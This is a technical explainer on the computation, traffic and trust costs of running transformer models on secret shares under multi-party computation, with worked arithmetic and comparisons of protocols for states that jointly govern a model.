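# The cost of running large transformers under multi-party computation

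## What it means to run a transformer on secret shares

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a function together without revealing their inputs to one another. Cryptographers have worked on it since the early 1980s, and since about 2022 many research groups have applied it to transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. A transformer performs a long, fixed sequence of arithmetic on the user's text and the model's weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers produced by training. Inference means carrying out that arithmetic for one query. In ordinary (plaintext) inference, the machine can read both the weights and the query. Under MPC, no single party can read either, but inference requires far more computation and network traffic and takes much longer.

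Several parties, say three governments, jointly hold a model. Each party has a secret share of every weight, one of the random-looking numbers that together make up the weight. A user splits a question into shares in the same way and sends one to each party. The parties run the whole network on shares and return their shares of the answer to the user, who combines them. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which describes a three-party system from the Chinese company Ant Group, states that this works because every layer starts from shares of the previous layer's output and of the weights, and ends with shares of its own output. Layers can therefore be chained to any depth, and no intermediate value appears in readable form.

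Secret sharing hides the weights and the query. It usually does not hide the architecture, the matrix dimensions or the length of the text, according to an audit of 62 systems, *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026). It also does not stop anyone from learning about the model by studying its answers, and Dong and colleagues exclude such attacks from their guarantee.

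A simpler arrangement would give each party different layers of the model. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed this as a less computationally demanding substitute for MPC. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version for states, in which an internationally monitored data centre runs a small but crucial part of the model, such as a single layer. Each party can read the weights in its own part, whereas a single secret share reveals nothing about the weight behind it. The full model also stays secret only until someone retrains the missing layers.

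### Adding and multiplying shares

In additive secret sharing, the shares of a value add up to that value modulo some number $Q$, meaning that only the remainder after division by $Q$ counts. For example, suppose $Q = 100$ and the owner of a secret weight, 7, wants to split it between two parties, A and B. The owner draws a random number between 0 and 99, say 62, and gives it to A. B gets $7 - 62 = -55$, which is 45 modulo 100. A learns nothing about the weight from its share, because A would be just as likely to hold 62 if the weight were 8 and B held 46. The query contains the secret number 5, which its owner splits in the same way.

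| Value | Secret | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 7 | 62 | 45 |
| Query | 5 | 91 | 14 |
| Sum | 12 | 53 | 59 |

To add the two secrets, each party adds its own column. A gets $62 + 91 = 153$, or 53, and B gets $45 + 14 = 59$. These are shares of 12, since $53 + 59 = 112$, and neither party has sent a message. Multiplying a secret by a public number also requires no messages. To triple the weight, A and B each triple their share.

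Multiplying two secrets is harder. If each party multiplies its own column, A gets $62 \times 91 = 5642$, or 42, and B gets $45 \times 14 = 630$, or 30. The sum is 72, while the right answer is 35. Writing out the product shows what went missing:

$$(62 + 45)(91 + 14) = 62 \cdot 91 + 45 \cdot 14 + 62 \cdot 14 + 45 \cdot 91.$$

The last two terms are 68 and 95 modulo 100, which bring the total to 235, or 35 modulo 100. But each of these terms combines a share that only A holds with a share that only B holds, so the parties have to communicate without disclosing their shares. Knott, Venkataraman and colleagues do this in *CrypTen*, a software framework that Facebook AI Research published in 2021, with Beaver triples, which are secret-shared random numbers that mask the two factors and are used up by each multiplication. The parties can handle all the entries of a matrix product in the same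 exchange of messages, so a larger multiplication requires them to send more data but not to wait more often.

### Fractions as integers

The example used whole numbers, whereas most weights are small fractions. Protocols therefore store a real number $r$ as an integer,

$$x = \lfloor r \cdot 2^f \rceil \bmod Q,$$

where $f$ is the number of bits set aside for the fraction and the brackets mean rounding. The result is a fixed-point number. With $f = 12$ the scale is 4,096, so 0.75 becomes 3,072 and 1.5 becomes 6,144. Negative numbers occupy the upper half of the range: modulo 100, the integer 93 would stand for −7. Multiplication doubles the number of fraction bits. The product of 3,072 and 6,144 is 18,874,368, which is 1.125 at a scale of $2^{24}$, and a truncation step has to drop the surplus 12 bits to give 4,608, which is 1.125 at the old scale.

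These integers are long. Dong and colleagues use 64 bits, 18 of them for the fraction. Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues use between 37 and 51 bits, with 12 for the fraction, in *Sigma*, a two-party system from Microsoft Research. Plaintext inference commonly needs 16 bits or fewer because it uses floating-point numbers, whose exponents move the binary point as values grow or shrink. On shares, no party can see how large a value is, so none can simply shift the point. Protocols for floating-point arithmetic on shares exist, but they require far more communication. For GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, Gupta and colleagues put their traffic at 1.1 terabytes for the nonlinear functions GELU and softmax alone. The fixed-point protocols in *Sigma* needed about 4 gigabytes for the entire inference.

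A fixed-point format must have room for the largest value in a calculation, including intermediate results. Llama2-7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion weights, represents each piece of text as 4,096 numbers, so a typical entry of a matrix product is a sum of 4,096 products. With 12 fraction bits in each factor, every product has 24. Adding 4,096 of them can lengthen the result by another 12 bits, and the sign takes one more. That makes 37 bits before counting the whole-number part of a single product. If the total is too large for the format, it wraps around, as 105 becomes 5 modulo 100, and the result is meaningless rather than slightly inaccurate. The worst case seldom happens, since positive and negative terms cancel. Gupta and colleagues chose the width by experiment, making it large enough for the shared model to match the accuracy of the ordinary one. BERT-tiny, a text classifier with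 4.4 million weights, needed 37 bits, and Llama2-7B needed 48.

Truncation can also require wider numbers. In the form that takes the least work, each party shortens its own share, which occasionally produces a badly wrong result. For two parties, Knott, Venkataraman and colleagues give the probability of failure as $x/Q$ in *Supplemental Material for CRYPTEN*, where $x$ is the stored integer. A product worth 8, with 36 fraction bits, is stored as $2^{39}$. Truncating it this way would fail about once in 34 million times with 64-bit numbers ($Q = 2^{64}$), which is tolerable for many purposes, but once in 32 times with 44-bit numbers.

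### Inside one layer

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each. This lookup requires extra computation on shares because the parties must fetch a row of a table without knowing which row. Dong and colleagues compare the secret token with every entry in the vocabulary, which yields a shared list with a 1 at the matching entry and 0 everywhere else, and multiply that list by the table. Doing this for every token gives a matrix $X$ with one row per token, which then passes through a stack of layers that have the same structure but different weights.

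Each layer begins with attention, which lets every token draw on others. Three weight matrices turn $X$ into queries, keys and values, $Q = XW^Q$, $K = XW^K$ and $V = XW^V$ (this $Q$ has nothing to do with the modulus above). The layer then computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key vector and $M$ is a mask that, in text-generating models, keeps a token from drawing on later ones. Models do this several times in parallel with different weights, and each copy is a head. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

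$$\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i - x_{\max}}}{\sum_j e^{x_j - x_{\max}}}.$$

Subtracting the largest score $x_{\max}$ keeps the exponentials from overflowing without changing the exact result, but the parties must then find the largest of a row of secret numbers. *SecFormer* (2024), a proposal for faster private inference, names the exponential, the division and the maximum as the three obstacles in softmax, and the maximum as the biggest.

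After attention comes a feed-forward network, which treats each token separately. In its basic form it multiplies by one matrix, applies an activation function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1x + b_1) + b_2.$$

The activation $\phi$ is usually one of two smooth curves. GELU appears in BERT and the GPT-2 family, SiLU in the Llama models:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) = \frac{x}{2}\left(1 + \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt 2}\right)\right), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

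Here erf is the error function familiar from the normal distribution. Both curves are close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $x$ for large positive ones. Llama models also have a third matrix in the feed-forward network and multiply its output entry by entry with the output of SiLU.

Around these two blocks the model adds each block's input to its output, which is free on shares, and normalizes the numbers to keep them in a steady range. For a vector with $k$ entries, mean $m$ and variance $v$, layer normalization computes

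$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i - m}{\sqrt{v}} + \beta_i,$$

with trained parameters $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$. The Llama models use root-mean-square (RMS) normalization, which skips the mean and the added constant:

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_j x_j^2}}.$$

After the last layer, one more matrix multiplication gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model's next token comes from those scores.

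Researchers divide a transformer's operations into linear layers (the matrix multiplications) and nonlinear functions (softmax, the activations and the normalizations). They separate the two because the parties can already add and multiply shares, which is all a matrix product requires. Exponentials, divisions, square roots and comparisons have no direct counterpart on shares, so the parties have to compute them in many smaller steps. For a text of 128 tokens, Gupta and colleagues count 45,088,768 evaluations of SiLU in Llama2-7B. The same text takes 131,072 softmaxes, one for each of 128 rows in 32 heads in 32 layers, and 8,192 reciprocal square roots for the normalizations.

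### Four costs

Writers on AI policy tend to give the overhead of MPC as a single slowdown factor. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) gives a factor of 100 for encrypted deep learning. In 2018 Martic and colleagues quoted a factor of more than 24 for the computation in each multiplication, along with more than 16 bytes of traffic for each product of two 16-bit numbers. Such factors are hard to apply to another model or another network because they combine overheads that grow for different reasons, so an estimate needs four separate quantities.

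Local computation, the arithmetic that each party does on its own machines, takes more work than the plaintext computation, partly because the integers are so wide. The standard libraries for graphics processors (GPUs) multiply floating-point numbers, so Knott and colleagues split each 64-bit integer into four 16-bit pieces and added ten products of pieces to get one product of the original integers.

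The number of bytes the parties send each other depends on how many secret values an operation handles and how many bits each value takes. In BERT-large, a text classifier with 330 million weights, Gupta and colleagues needed 50 bits per number in the linear layers, 44 in GELU and 39 in softmax. They cut traffic by 35 percent by packing these numbers tightly instead of sending each one in a standard-sized computer word.

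A round is one exchange of messages that must finish before the next step can begin, so the number of rounds is the number of times the parties must wait for messages. A million independent multiplications can share a single round, but a chain of ten multiplications, each using the previous result, takes ten rounds.

The fourth quantity is preprocessed material, which consists of the random numbers and keys that the parties receive or generate in a preprocessing phase, before they know the input. Beaver triples are one example. The online phase starts when the query arrives and uses up this material. Preparing it early shortens the wait for an answer, but somebody still has to produce it, store it and move it to where the computation happens. On BERT-large, Gupta and colleagues found that copying keys from main memory to the GPU took half of the run time.

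Local computation, bytes and rounds combine into a rough formula for the online time:

$$T \approx C + \frac{B}{W} + R\,\tau.$$

$C$ is the time for local computation, $B$ the volume of data, $W$ the bandwidth of the connection, $R$ the number of rounds, and $\tau$ the delay of one round. That delay is half a round-trip time if the parties send simultaneously, and a full one if one party has to answer the other. Suppose a computation sends 10 gigabytes in 1,000 rounds. On the local network that Gupta and colleagues used, with 9.4 gigabits per second and a round trip of 0.05 milliseconds, the data would take about 8.5 seconds and the rounds at most 0.05 seconds. Over a connection with 1 gigabit per second and a round trip of 100 milliseconds, the data would take 80 seconds and the rounds between 50 and 100 seconds.

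### Two uses of the same tools

Most of the research that supplies these figures assumes a company that wants to keep its model secret and a client who wants to keep a query secret. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines private inference this way. In *MPCFormer* (2022), an early system, the user supplies the data and the provider supplies the model. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues audited, 43 have a two-party or client-server design. States that share a model would use the same tools for what Martic and colleagues call shared governance, in which each party has to consent every time the model runs. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, consider joint control for parties that have pooled data, computing power or talent to build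 a model, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* mentions state-backed institutes as possible partners. A company can read its own weights, and some protocols use this to make the matrix multiplications more efficient. States sharing a model would lose this advantage, because none of them may read the weights, so every weight stays secret-shared. Li and colleagues point out that a party can halt the inference by refusing to send its messages. That is an outage for a commercial service, but it is what states want if they are seeking a veto over each use of a model. The number of states needed to exercise the veto depends on the sharing scheme.

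## Choosing who computes and how many may collude

In every MPC protocol, up to some number $t$ of the $n$ parties can collude by pooling everything they see and still not learn the secrets. In an honest-majority protocol, $t$ is less than half of $n$. In a dishonest-majority protocol, it can be up to $n - 1$, so one honest party is enough to keep the weights secret. *SoK* (2025), a survey of MPC protocols, describes dishonest-majority protocols as typically more complex and requiring more communication. States that want to share a model have to choose $t$ first, because it determines which protocols they can use and therefore which published performance figures apply to them.

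The table compares four arrangements, all with semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see.

| Arrangement | Who can reconstruct the weights | What happens if one party withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties and a dealer | The two parties together, or the dealer with either of them | Inference stops at once if a computing party leaves, and after the stock of random numbers runs out if the dealer leaves |
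| Server and client, no dealer | The server already has them | The client's query fails, but the server can still run the model alone |
| Three parties, at most one corrupt | Any two parties | Inference stops until the other two bring in a replacement |
| $n$ parties, up to $n-1$ corrupt | All $n$ together, or a dealer (if there is one) with any single party | Inference stops, and the others cannot recover the weights without the missing share |

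### Two parties and a dealer

Some protocols use a dealer, who hands out random numbers before the computation starts and then takes no part in it. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) lists three common settings: two parties with a dealer, two parties without one, and three parties with an honest majority. In *Sigma*, a two-party system by Gupta and colleagues, the dealer supplies keys for function secret sharing (FSS), which splits a function into two keys, one for each party. In *CrypTen*, by Knott and colleagues, the dealer supplies Beaver triples, which any number of parties can use. Neither dealer receives a share of the weights or the query.

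The parties must still trust the dealer. To multiply a shared weight by a shared query in *CrypTen*, they subtract a random mask from each and reveal the differences to one another. Suppose the weight is 7, as in the earlier example, and the dealer chose the mask 38. The parties then reveal $7 - 38 = -31$, which is 69 modulo 100. They can learn nothing about the weight from this number, just as they can learn nothing from a single share. But the dealer knows the mask, so if one party passes on the 69, the dealer can add 38 to get 107, which is 7 modulo 100. A dealer who kept the masks could do this years later with one party's old files.

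The weights stay secret only if no two of the three organizations collude. The dealer can also stop inference by no longer delivering random numbers, but only after the parties use up their stock. Each inference uses its own random numbers, so parties with enough for 1,000 inferences can run the model 1,000 more times after deliveries stop.

### A server that owns the model

*BOLT* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for a dealer by using homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on data without decrypting it. The client encrypts its numbers and sends them to the server, which multiplies them by the weights, adds a random mask and returns the result. The client and server then have one share each. They compute the nonlinear functions on these shares using oblivious transfer, a protocol in which one party picks one of several messages and the sender does not find out which.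 BumbleBee (2025) has the same two parties, a server with a model and a client with a query.

Because the server can read its own weights, most of the multiplications take less computation. BERT-base, the text classifier with 110 million weights on which Pang and colleagues tested their system, performs about 931 million multiplications per layer for a text of 128 tokens. In about 906 million of them, or 97 percent, one factor is a weight, so the server can multiply an encrypted number by a readable one. The remaining 3 percent, inside attention, multiply two hidden numbers. For these, Pang and colleagues had to design separate methods, which add more noise to the encrypted data and so require larger encryption parameters. Applying the simpler method to the product of queries and keys would have taken 128 times as many ciphertexts for one of the two matrices.

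If two states held the weights as shares, both factors would be hidden in every multiplication. For a matrix of activations $X$ and a weight matrix $W$, the states A and B would have to compute

$$(X_A + X_B)(W_A + W_B) = X_AW_A + X_BW_B + X_AW_B + X_BW_A.$$

Each state can compute one of the first two terms alone. For $X_AW_B$, A could encrypt its share of the activations and B could multiply the ciphertext by its own share of the weights, as a client and a server would. For $X_BW_A$, they would swap roles. The two states need two encrypted products per weight matrix, while a server that owns the model needs one, and both states would need the hardware for the server's work. The matrix-multiplication overheads of BOLT, BumbleBee and other client-server systems therefore do not apply to a model whose weights no single party holds.

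Client-server systems also give the client no control over the model. If a client withdraws, only its own query ends, and the server can still answer other clients or run the model without multi-party computation.

### Three parties, of whom one may be corrupt

The three-party system of Dong and colleagues secret-shares all the weights and needs no dealer. It uses replicated secret sharing, which splits each value into three shares and gives every party two of them. The weight 7 could become 20, 31 and 56, which add up to 107, or 7 modulo 100. Party A would hold 20 and 31, party B 31 and 56, and party C 56 and 20. Each party lacks one share and so learns nothing on its own, but any two parties together have all three.

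Holding two shares each makes multiplication easy. If $x$ and $y$ both consist of three shares, their product has nine terms, from $x_0y_0$ to $x_2y_2$. For every term, some party holds both factors:

| Party | Holds shares | Computes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 1 | $x_0y_0 + x_1y_0 + x_0y_1$ |
| B | 1 and 2 | $x_1y_1 + x_2y_1 + x_1y_2$ |
| C | 2 and 0 | $x_2y_2 + x_0y_2 + x_2y_0$ |

Each party then masks its sum and sends it to one neighbour, so that every party again holds two shares. The masks add up to zero, and the parties can generate them among themselves.

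Dong and colleagues point out that a dealer system also has three participants. If these are the model owner, the client and the dealer, the participants are the same as in *MPCFormer*. Any two of the three can break either arrangement by colluding. But a dealer can deliver its material the day before and go offline, whereas the three parties in replicated secret sharing all need fast connections to one another for the whole computation.

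If C stops sending messages, inference stops, but A and B together still hold every share. A could send 20 to a new party D, B could send 56, and the service would resume without any single party reading the weight. C can therefore interrupt the use of the model but not prevent it permanently. This is unavoidable, because any group that can run the model without the others also holds enough shares to reconstruct it. States that want a permanent veto for every member have to accept that one member can shut the service down.

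### Many parties, of whom all but one may collude

A permanent veto requires a scheme in which every share is necessary. Additive sharing among $n$ parties works this way. Both *CrypTen* and the $n$-party protocol in *LRD-MPC* (2026), a proposal for more efficient inference, protect the secrets against up to $n-1$ colluding parties. The veto is stronger than most governments would expect, because a state that deletes its shares destroys the model for everyone unless somebody has kept a copy.

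*CrypTen*'s limit of $n-1$ colluding parties counts only the computing parties, not the dealer. Every computing party sees the masked values, so the dealer needs the help of just one to recover the weights. If eight states used the system, seven of them together could learn nothing about the weights, but one of them and the dealer could read the entire model. *SoK* describes another family of dishonest-majority protocols, SPDZ, that can run without a dealer. The survey also covers protocols that become more efficient if at least two parties are honest instead of one. That assumption may be acceptable for ten states.

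States can also choose a collusion limit lower than $n-1$. In Shamir secret sharing, a secret is the value of a random polynomial of degree $d$ at one point, and each party receives the polynomial's value at a different point. Any $d$ parties learn nothing about the secret, while $d+1$ can reconstruct it. Multiplying two shared values gives a polynomial of degree $2d$, so $2d+1$ parties must take part. With nine states and $d = 3$, three colluding states would learn nothing, but four could reconstruct the weights. Multiplication would require seven states, so in principle two could leave without stopping the service.

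*High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the traffic of this scheme by packing $k$ secrets into one polynomial. Packing lowers the number of parties who may collude to $d-k+1$, so packing two secrets per polynomial would reduce it from three to two in the example. The protocols cut total traffic by a factor of up to 6.8 compared with an earlier protocol based on Shamir sharing. They are for convolutional networks, which mostly process images, and do not include softmax or GELU. *Scalable Honest-majority MPC for Machine Learning from Mixed Secret Sharings* (Li, Hao and Chen, 2026) uses packing only for the nonlinear functions and ordinary Shamir sharing for the matrix multiplications. It reports 3.6 to 6.1 times less traffic than the same earlier protocol.

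### Finding a dealer, or replacing it

The dealer cannot be one of the states taking part in the computation, because a state that both knew the masks and saw the masked values could read every weight without colluding with anyone. Every state also has to trust the dealer not to collude with any of the others. For companies, a reputable third firm may be acceptable. Rival states would find it harder to agree on a dealer, and harder still as their number grows, because each new member is another possible accomplice.

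A neutral country or an international organization could act as the dealer, although intelligence services would have a strong reason to infiltrate either. A sealed machine in a jointly monitored data centre could also do it. A dealer is easier to monitor than a model server because it only generates random numbers, never needs the weights or a query, and could have a physically one-way connection to the outside. States might therefore trust a sealed machine as a dealer even if they wouldn't trust one to run the whole model. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the machine keeps no masks and that nobody can predict them.

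The dealer can also make a product come out wrong, without learning anything, by handing out a triple in which $c$ is not equal to $ab$. The parties can look for such errors by opening some triples at random and discarding them, so the dealer has to produce more triples than the computation uses.

Replacing the dealer with a protocol removes the need to trust a dealer, but the parties must then do the dealer's work. Knott and colleagues name homomorphic encryption and oblivious transfer as ways of generating Beaver triples without a dealer. For function secret sharing, Cheng, Xia and colleagues, in *Mosformer* (2025), have the three parties take turns generating keys for the other two, so none has a special position. They tested BERT-base with 128 tokens and semi-honest parties, using three servers on a network with 1 gigabit per second. Preprocessing, which happens before the query arrives,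 took 323 seconds and 40.4 gigabytes of traffic, about 35 times the traffic of the online phase, which took 20 seconds and 1.15 gigabytes.

Dropping the dealer does not account for all of this, since a dealer would also have to send keys. SHAFT, a two-party system with a dealer, provides a rough comparison. In the same tests, it needed 4.9 gigabytes for preprocessing, an eighth as much. But it sent 10.5 gigabytes online, nine times as much as Mosformer, because it uses a different method for the nonlinear functions.

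### What each additional party costs

Most protocols for deep learning support at most four parties, as Zhang and colleagues note, so there are few measurements of how the cost grows with the number of parties. Knott and colleagues ran *CrypTen* with up to eight parties on a simple text classifier, the speech recognizer Wav2Letter and two image classifiers, including the 12-layer transformer ViT-B/16.

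The text classifier and Wav2Letter ran roughly 300 to 1,000 times slower than in plaintext, depending on the number of parties, so going from two parties to eight multiplied the time by about three at most. Knott and colleagues report that the vision transformer took 8.47 seconds per image with two parties. Its traffic was particularly high because every attention layer computes softmax.

The number of rounds grew in steps. To compare two secret numbers, the parties convert their shares to binary and add the results in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, until one number is left. Two parties need one stage of addition and eight need three, so the rounds increase whenever the number of parties passes a power of two, at three, five and nine parties. The text classifier needs no comparisons, and its rounds increased only once, from two parties to three, because dividing a shared value by a public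 number takes more steps with more than two parties. On one of the image classifiers, the rounds grew faster because *CrypTen* switched to a method of addition that uses less memory when the GPUs ran out. With that method, the rounds rise in proportion to the number of parties.

With more parties, traffic grows faster than the number of rounds. Adding eight binary numbers takes seven additions instead of the one needed for two numbers, though some of the seven can share a round. Every party also needs every masked value the group reveals. If each party sends its share directly to all the others, two parties send two messages for each value and eight parties send 56. Parties in a three-party protocol avoid this by messaging only particular neighbours. *LRD-MPC* likewise uses broadcast channels for its $n$-party protocol and direct messages for its three-party one.

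These results make the eight-party case look faster than it would be on separate machines, because all the parties ran on a single machine, each with its own GPU. Knott and colleagues give the throughput between two such GPUs as 600 gigabytes per second, about 20 times that of a fast data-centre connection between two machines. Even on one machine, communication took 63 percent of the inference time for Wav2Letter with eight parties. If the volume of data caused all of the communication time, placing the parties on separate machines in the same building would make inference about 13 times slower ($0.37 + 0.63 \times 20 \approx 13$). Connections between countries would be slower still.

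### Parties that break the rules

Rival states may break a protocol they agreed to follow. But according to Li and colleagues, most studies of private transformer inference assume semi-honest parties, on the grounds that the participants have some basic trust in one another.

A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way, so it can send false messages as well as refuse to send them. In the first example of secret sharing, A held 62 and B held 45 as shares of 7. If 7 were the model's answer and B sent 46 instead of 45, the user would compute $62 + 46 = 108$ and read the answer as 8, with no sign of an error. One state could use this to alter the answers that another state relies on. Some deviations can also reveal secrets that the protocol hides from parties who follow it.

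Protocols with malicious security add checks that expose such changes, commonly a message authentication code (MAC). The parties hold shares of a secret key $\alpha$, and alongside each value $x$ they compute shares of a tag, the product $\alpha x$. If $x$ is 7 and $\alpha$ is 17, the tag is 119. A party that changes 7 to 8 would also have to change 119 to 136, which it cannot do without knowing $\alpha$. If the key comes from a large enough range, guessing it almost always fails. The check adds work because the parties have to compute on the tags as well as the values.

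Mosformer was the first system with malicious security to run models such as BERT and GPT-2 without modifying or retraining them. It uses replicated secret sharing among three parties, at most one of whom may be corrupt. Two parties hold each share, so a party that misreports one contradicts the other holder. Comparisons require more work, because each pair of parties must carry out the comparison with keys from the third, after checking that the keys are well formed. With only one cheater, at least one of the three pairs has two honest parties, and a MAC check on the combined result catches errors that the cheater introduced elsewhere.

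Cheng and colleagues also built a version without the checks, so their measurements show what malicious security adds. They used ordinary processors and a 1 gigabit per second connection with 0.5 milliseconds of delay.

| Model and input | Parties | Online time | Online traffic | Preprocessing time | Preprocessing traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 128 tokens | Semi-honest | 20 s | 1.15 GB | 323 s | 40.4 GB |
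| BERT-base, 128 tokens | Malicious | 59 s | 4.60 GB | 548 s | 67.4 GB |
| GPT2-base, 64 tokens | Semi-honest | 9.7 s | 0.45 GB | 160 s | 20.2 GB |
| GPT2-base, 64 tokens | Malicious | 39 s | 3.07 GB | 274 s | 33.7 GB |

The checks made the online phase three to four times slower and multiplied its traffic by four on BERT-base and by almost seven on GPT2-base. Preprocessing took about 1.7 times as long. The system also saves time by using shorter numbers for the nonlinear functions. With these, it was 1.6 and 1.7 percent less accurate than plaintext inference on two BERT tasks and slightly more accurate on a third.

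Cheng and colleagues emphasize that the malicious version of Mosformer is faster online than several semi-honest systems. On BERT-base it took 59 seconds, compared with 185 for BumbleBee on the same machines. But BumbleBee has no separate preprocessing phase, so 185 seconds is its total time, and it uses 6.4 gigabytes. With preprocessing included, Mosformer needs 607 seconds and 72 gigabytes for one inference. A group of states that asks a few questions a day could prepare the keys overnight and would mainly notice the online time. If the model is in constant use, the total including preprocessing is the better measure, because the parties have to generate keys as fast as queries use them.

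A state can still veto the computation under malicious security. Mosformer guarantees security with abort, meaning that the honest parties stop when a check fails, so a cheating state can halt the computation but can no longer pass off a false answer as a true one. A failed check does not necessarily identify the cheater, which could matter to states that want to hold one another to an agreement.

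The checks become a bigger burden as the number of parties grows. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in existing maliciously secure frameworks, the traffic for nonlinear functions grows with the square of the number of parties. Its own many-party framework for large language models reduces this to linear growth. The paper reports run times up to 18.9 times shorter and traffic up to 103 times lower than those of two earlier frameworks, MP-SPDZ and MD-ML. These are best-case ratios against frameworks that were very slow on large models, so they do not show how long a particular model would take to run or how much traffic it would need.

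Few measurements of transformers cover more than three parties, and those by Knott and colleagues assume semi-honest parties, a trusted dealer and a single machine. Anyone estimating the overhead for five states on separate sites, with up to four of them corrupt, has to start from two-party and three-party results and add the overhead of the extra parties and checks.

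## Costing the matrix multiplications

Almost every weight in a transformer belongs to a matrix that multiplies the activations, the numbers passed between layers. The method the parties use to multiply two secret numbers determines the resources needed to do this matrix multiplication on secret shares.

### Multiplying with a Beaver triple

In the earlier example, A and B held shares of the query 5 and the weight 7, modulo 100. To multiply the two numbers, they need a triple from the dealer. The dealer draws a random mask for each factor, here $a = 21$ for the query and $b = 38$ for the weight, and computes $c = ab = 798$, or 98 modulo 100. It then splits $a$, $b$ and $c$ into shares.

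| Value | Secret | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query $x$ | 5 | 91 | 14 |
| Weight $w$ | 7 | 62 | 45 |
| Mask $a$ | 21 | 73 | 48 |
| Mask $b$ | 38 | 50 | 88 |
| Product $c$ | 98 | 33 | 65 |

Each party subtracts its shares of the masks from its shares of the secrets. A gets $91 - 73 = 18$ and $62 - 50 = 12$, and B gets $14 - 48 = 66$ and $45 - 88 = 57$ modulo 100. They send each other these results and add them up, so both now know the masked query $\varepsilon = 18 + 66 = 84$ and the masked weight $\delta = 12 + 57 = 69$. Since $x = \varepsilon + a$ and $w = \delta + b$, the product is

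$$xw = c + \varepsilon b + \delta a + \varepsilon\delta.$$

The parties know $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ and hold shares of everything else, so each can do the rest locally. A computes $33 + 84 \cdot 50 + 69 \cdot 73 + 84 \cdot 69 = 15{,}066$, which is 66 modulo 100. Only A adds the last term, since it must be counted once. B computes $65 + 84 \cdot 88 + 69 \cdot 48 = 10{,}769$, which is 69 modulo 100. Their shares sum to $66 + 69 = 135$, which is 35 modulo 100. The multiplication took one round, in which each party sent two numbers.

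A mask must not cover two different secrets. If $a$ masked two queries, the difference between the two opened numbers would equal the difference between the queries. A weight stays the same from one query to the next, so its mask can be reused. Masking 7 with 38 again gives 69 again, which reveals nothing new.

### From numbers to matrices

Knott and colleagues point out that the same formula works for matrices. Suppose the activations $X$ have $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and the weights $W$ have $n$ rows and $o$ columns. The dealer draws random matrices $G$ and $H$ of the same shapes and hands out shares of $G$, $H$ and $GH$. The parties open $E = X - G$ and $U = W - H$ and use

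$$XW = GH + EH + GU + EU.$$

Each party sends $mn$ elements for $E$ and $no$ for $U$. The abstract of *LRD-MPC* gives the traffic as $m \cdot n \cdot o$ elements, but the protocol described in the paper sends only these two masked matrices. For a 128-token prompt and one of the 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in Llama2-7B, $m \cdot n \cdot o$ is 2.1 billion, while $mn + no$ is 17.3 million.

Most of those 17.3 million numbers are masked weights. With 64-bit numbers, each party sends 134 megabytes for $U$ and 4.2 megabytes for $E$. The parties can open $U$ once, when they set up the model, and keep it. Each later query needs a fresh $G$ and $GH$ but can reuse $H$, so the parties send only $E$. From then on, the traffic depends on the number of activations, not the number of weights. Doubling the length of a layer's vectors quadruples the number of weights in its matrices but only doubles the number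 of activations the parties open.

The published traffic for *Sigma* is consistent with this. Gupta and colleagues measured 12.07 gigabytes for one pass of Llama2-7B over 128 tokens, whereas sending 7 billion masked weights of 48 bits each would have taken 42 gigabytes in one direction alone.

Reusing $H$ has a drawback for states that distrust their dealer. The dealer needs $H$, the mask on the weights, to compute $GH$ for every new query, so it has to keep $H$ for as long as it supplies triples. Alternatively, it can produce a large batch of triples for the same $H$ and then erase $H$, but the parties have to open the weights again under a new mask when the batch runs out.

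Attention also multiplies the queries by the keys and the softmax output by the values. Both matrices in each product are activations, which change with every input, so the parties have to open both each time.

Local arithmetic still grows with the number of weights. *LRD-MPC* counts about three times as many multiplications as in plaintext, for the terms $EH$, $GU$ and $EU$. Only one party has to compute $EU$, and it can combine it with its share of $GU$ because both contain $U$. That leaves two full-sized matrix products per party. Each party also has to hold both $U$ and its share of $H$. For 7 billion weights, these take 112 gigabytes in 64-bit numbers, compared with 14 gigabytes for the plaintext model at 16 bits per weight.

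### Three parties with replicated shares

The three-party protocol in *PUMA* needs neither triples nor opened weights, because for every term in a product, some party holds both factors. Let the weight 7 again have the shares 20, 31 and 56, and let the query 5 have the shares 44, 13 and 48.

1. Each party adds up its three terms. A gets $20 \cdot 44 + 31 \cdot 44 + 20 \cdot 13 = 2{,}504$, or 4 modulo 100. B gets 19 and C gets 12 in the same way, and $4 + 19 + 12 = 35$.
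2. Each party adds a mask. The three masks, say 27, 58 and 15, add up to zero modulo 100. To produce them without sending messages, each pair of parties agrees on a random seed once, and every party subtracts the output of one of its seeds from the output of the other. A now has 31, B has 77 and C has 27.
3. Each party sends its result to one neighbour. B sends 77 to A, C sends 27 to B, and A sends 31 to C. Every party again holds two of three shares, and the shares add up to 135, or 35.

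Without the masks, a neighbour could work backwards from the sum to the share it lacks.

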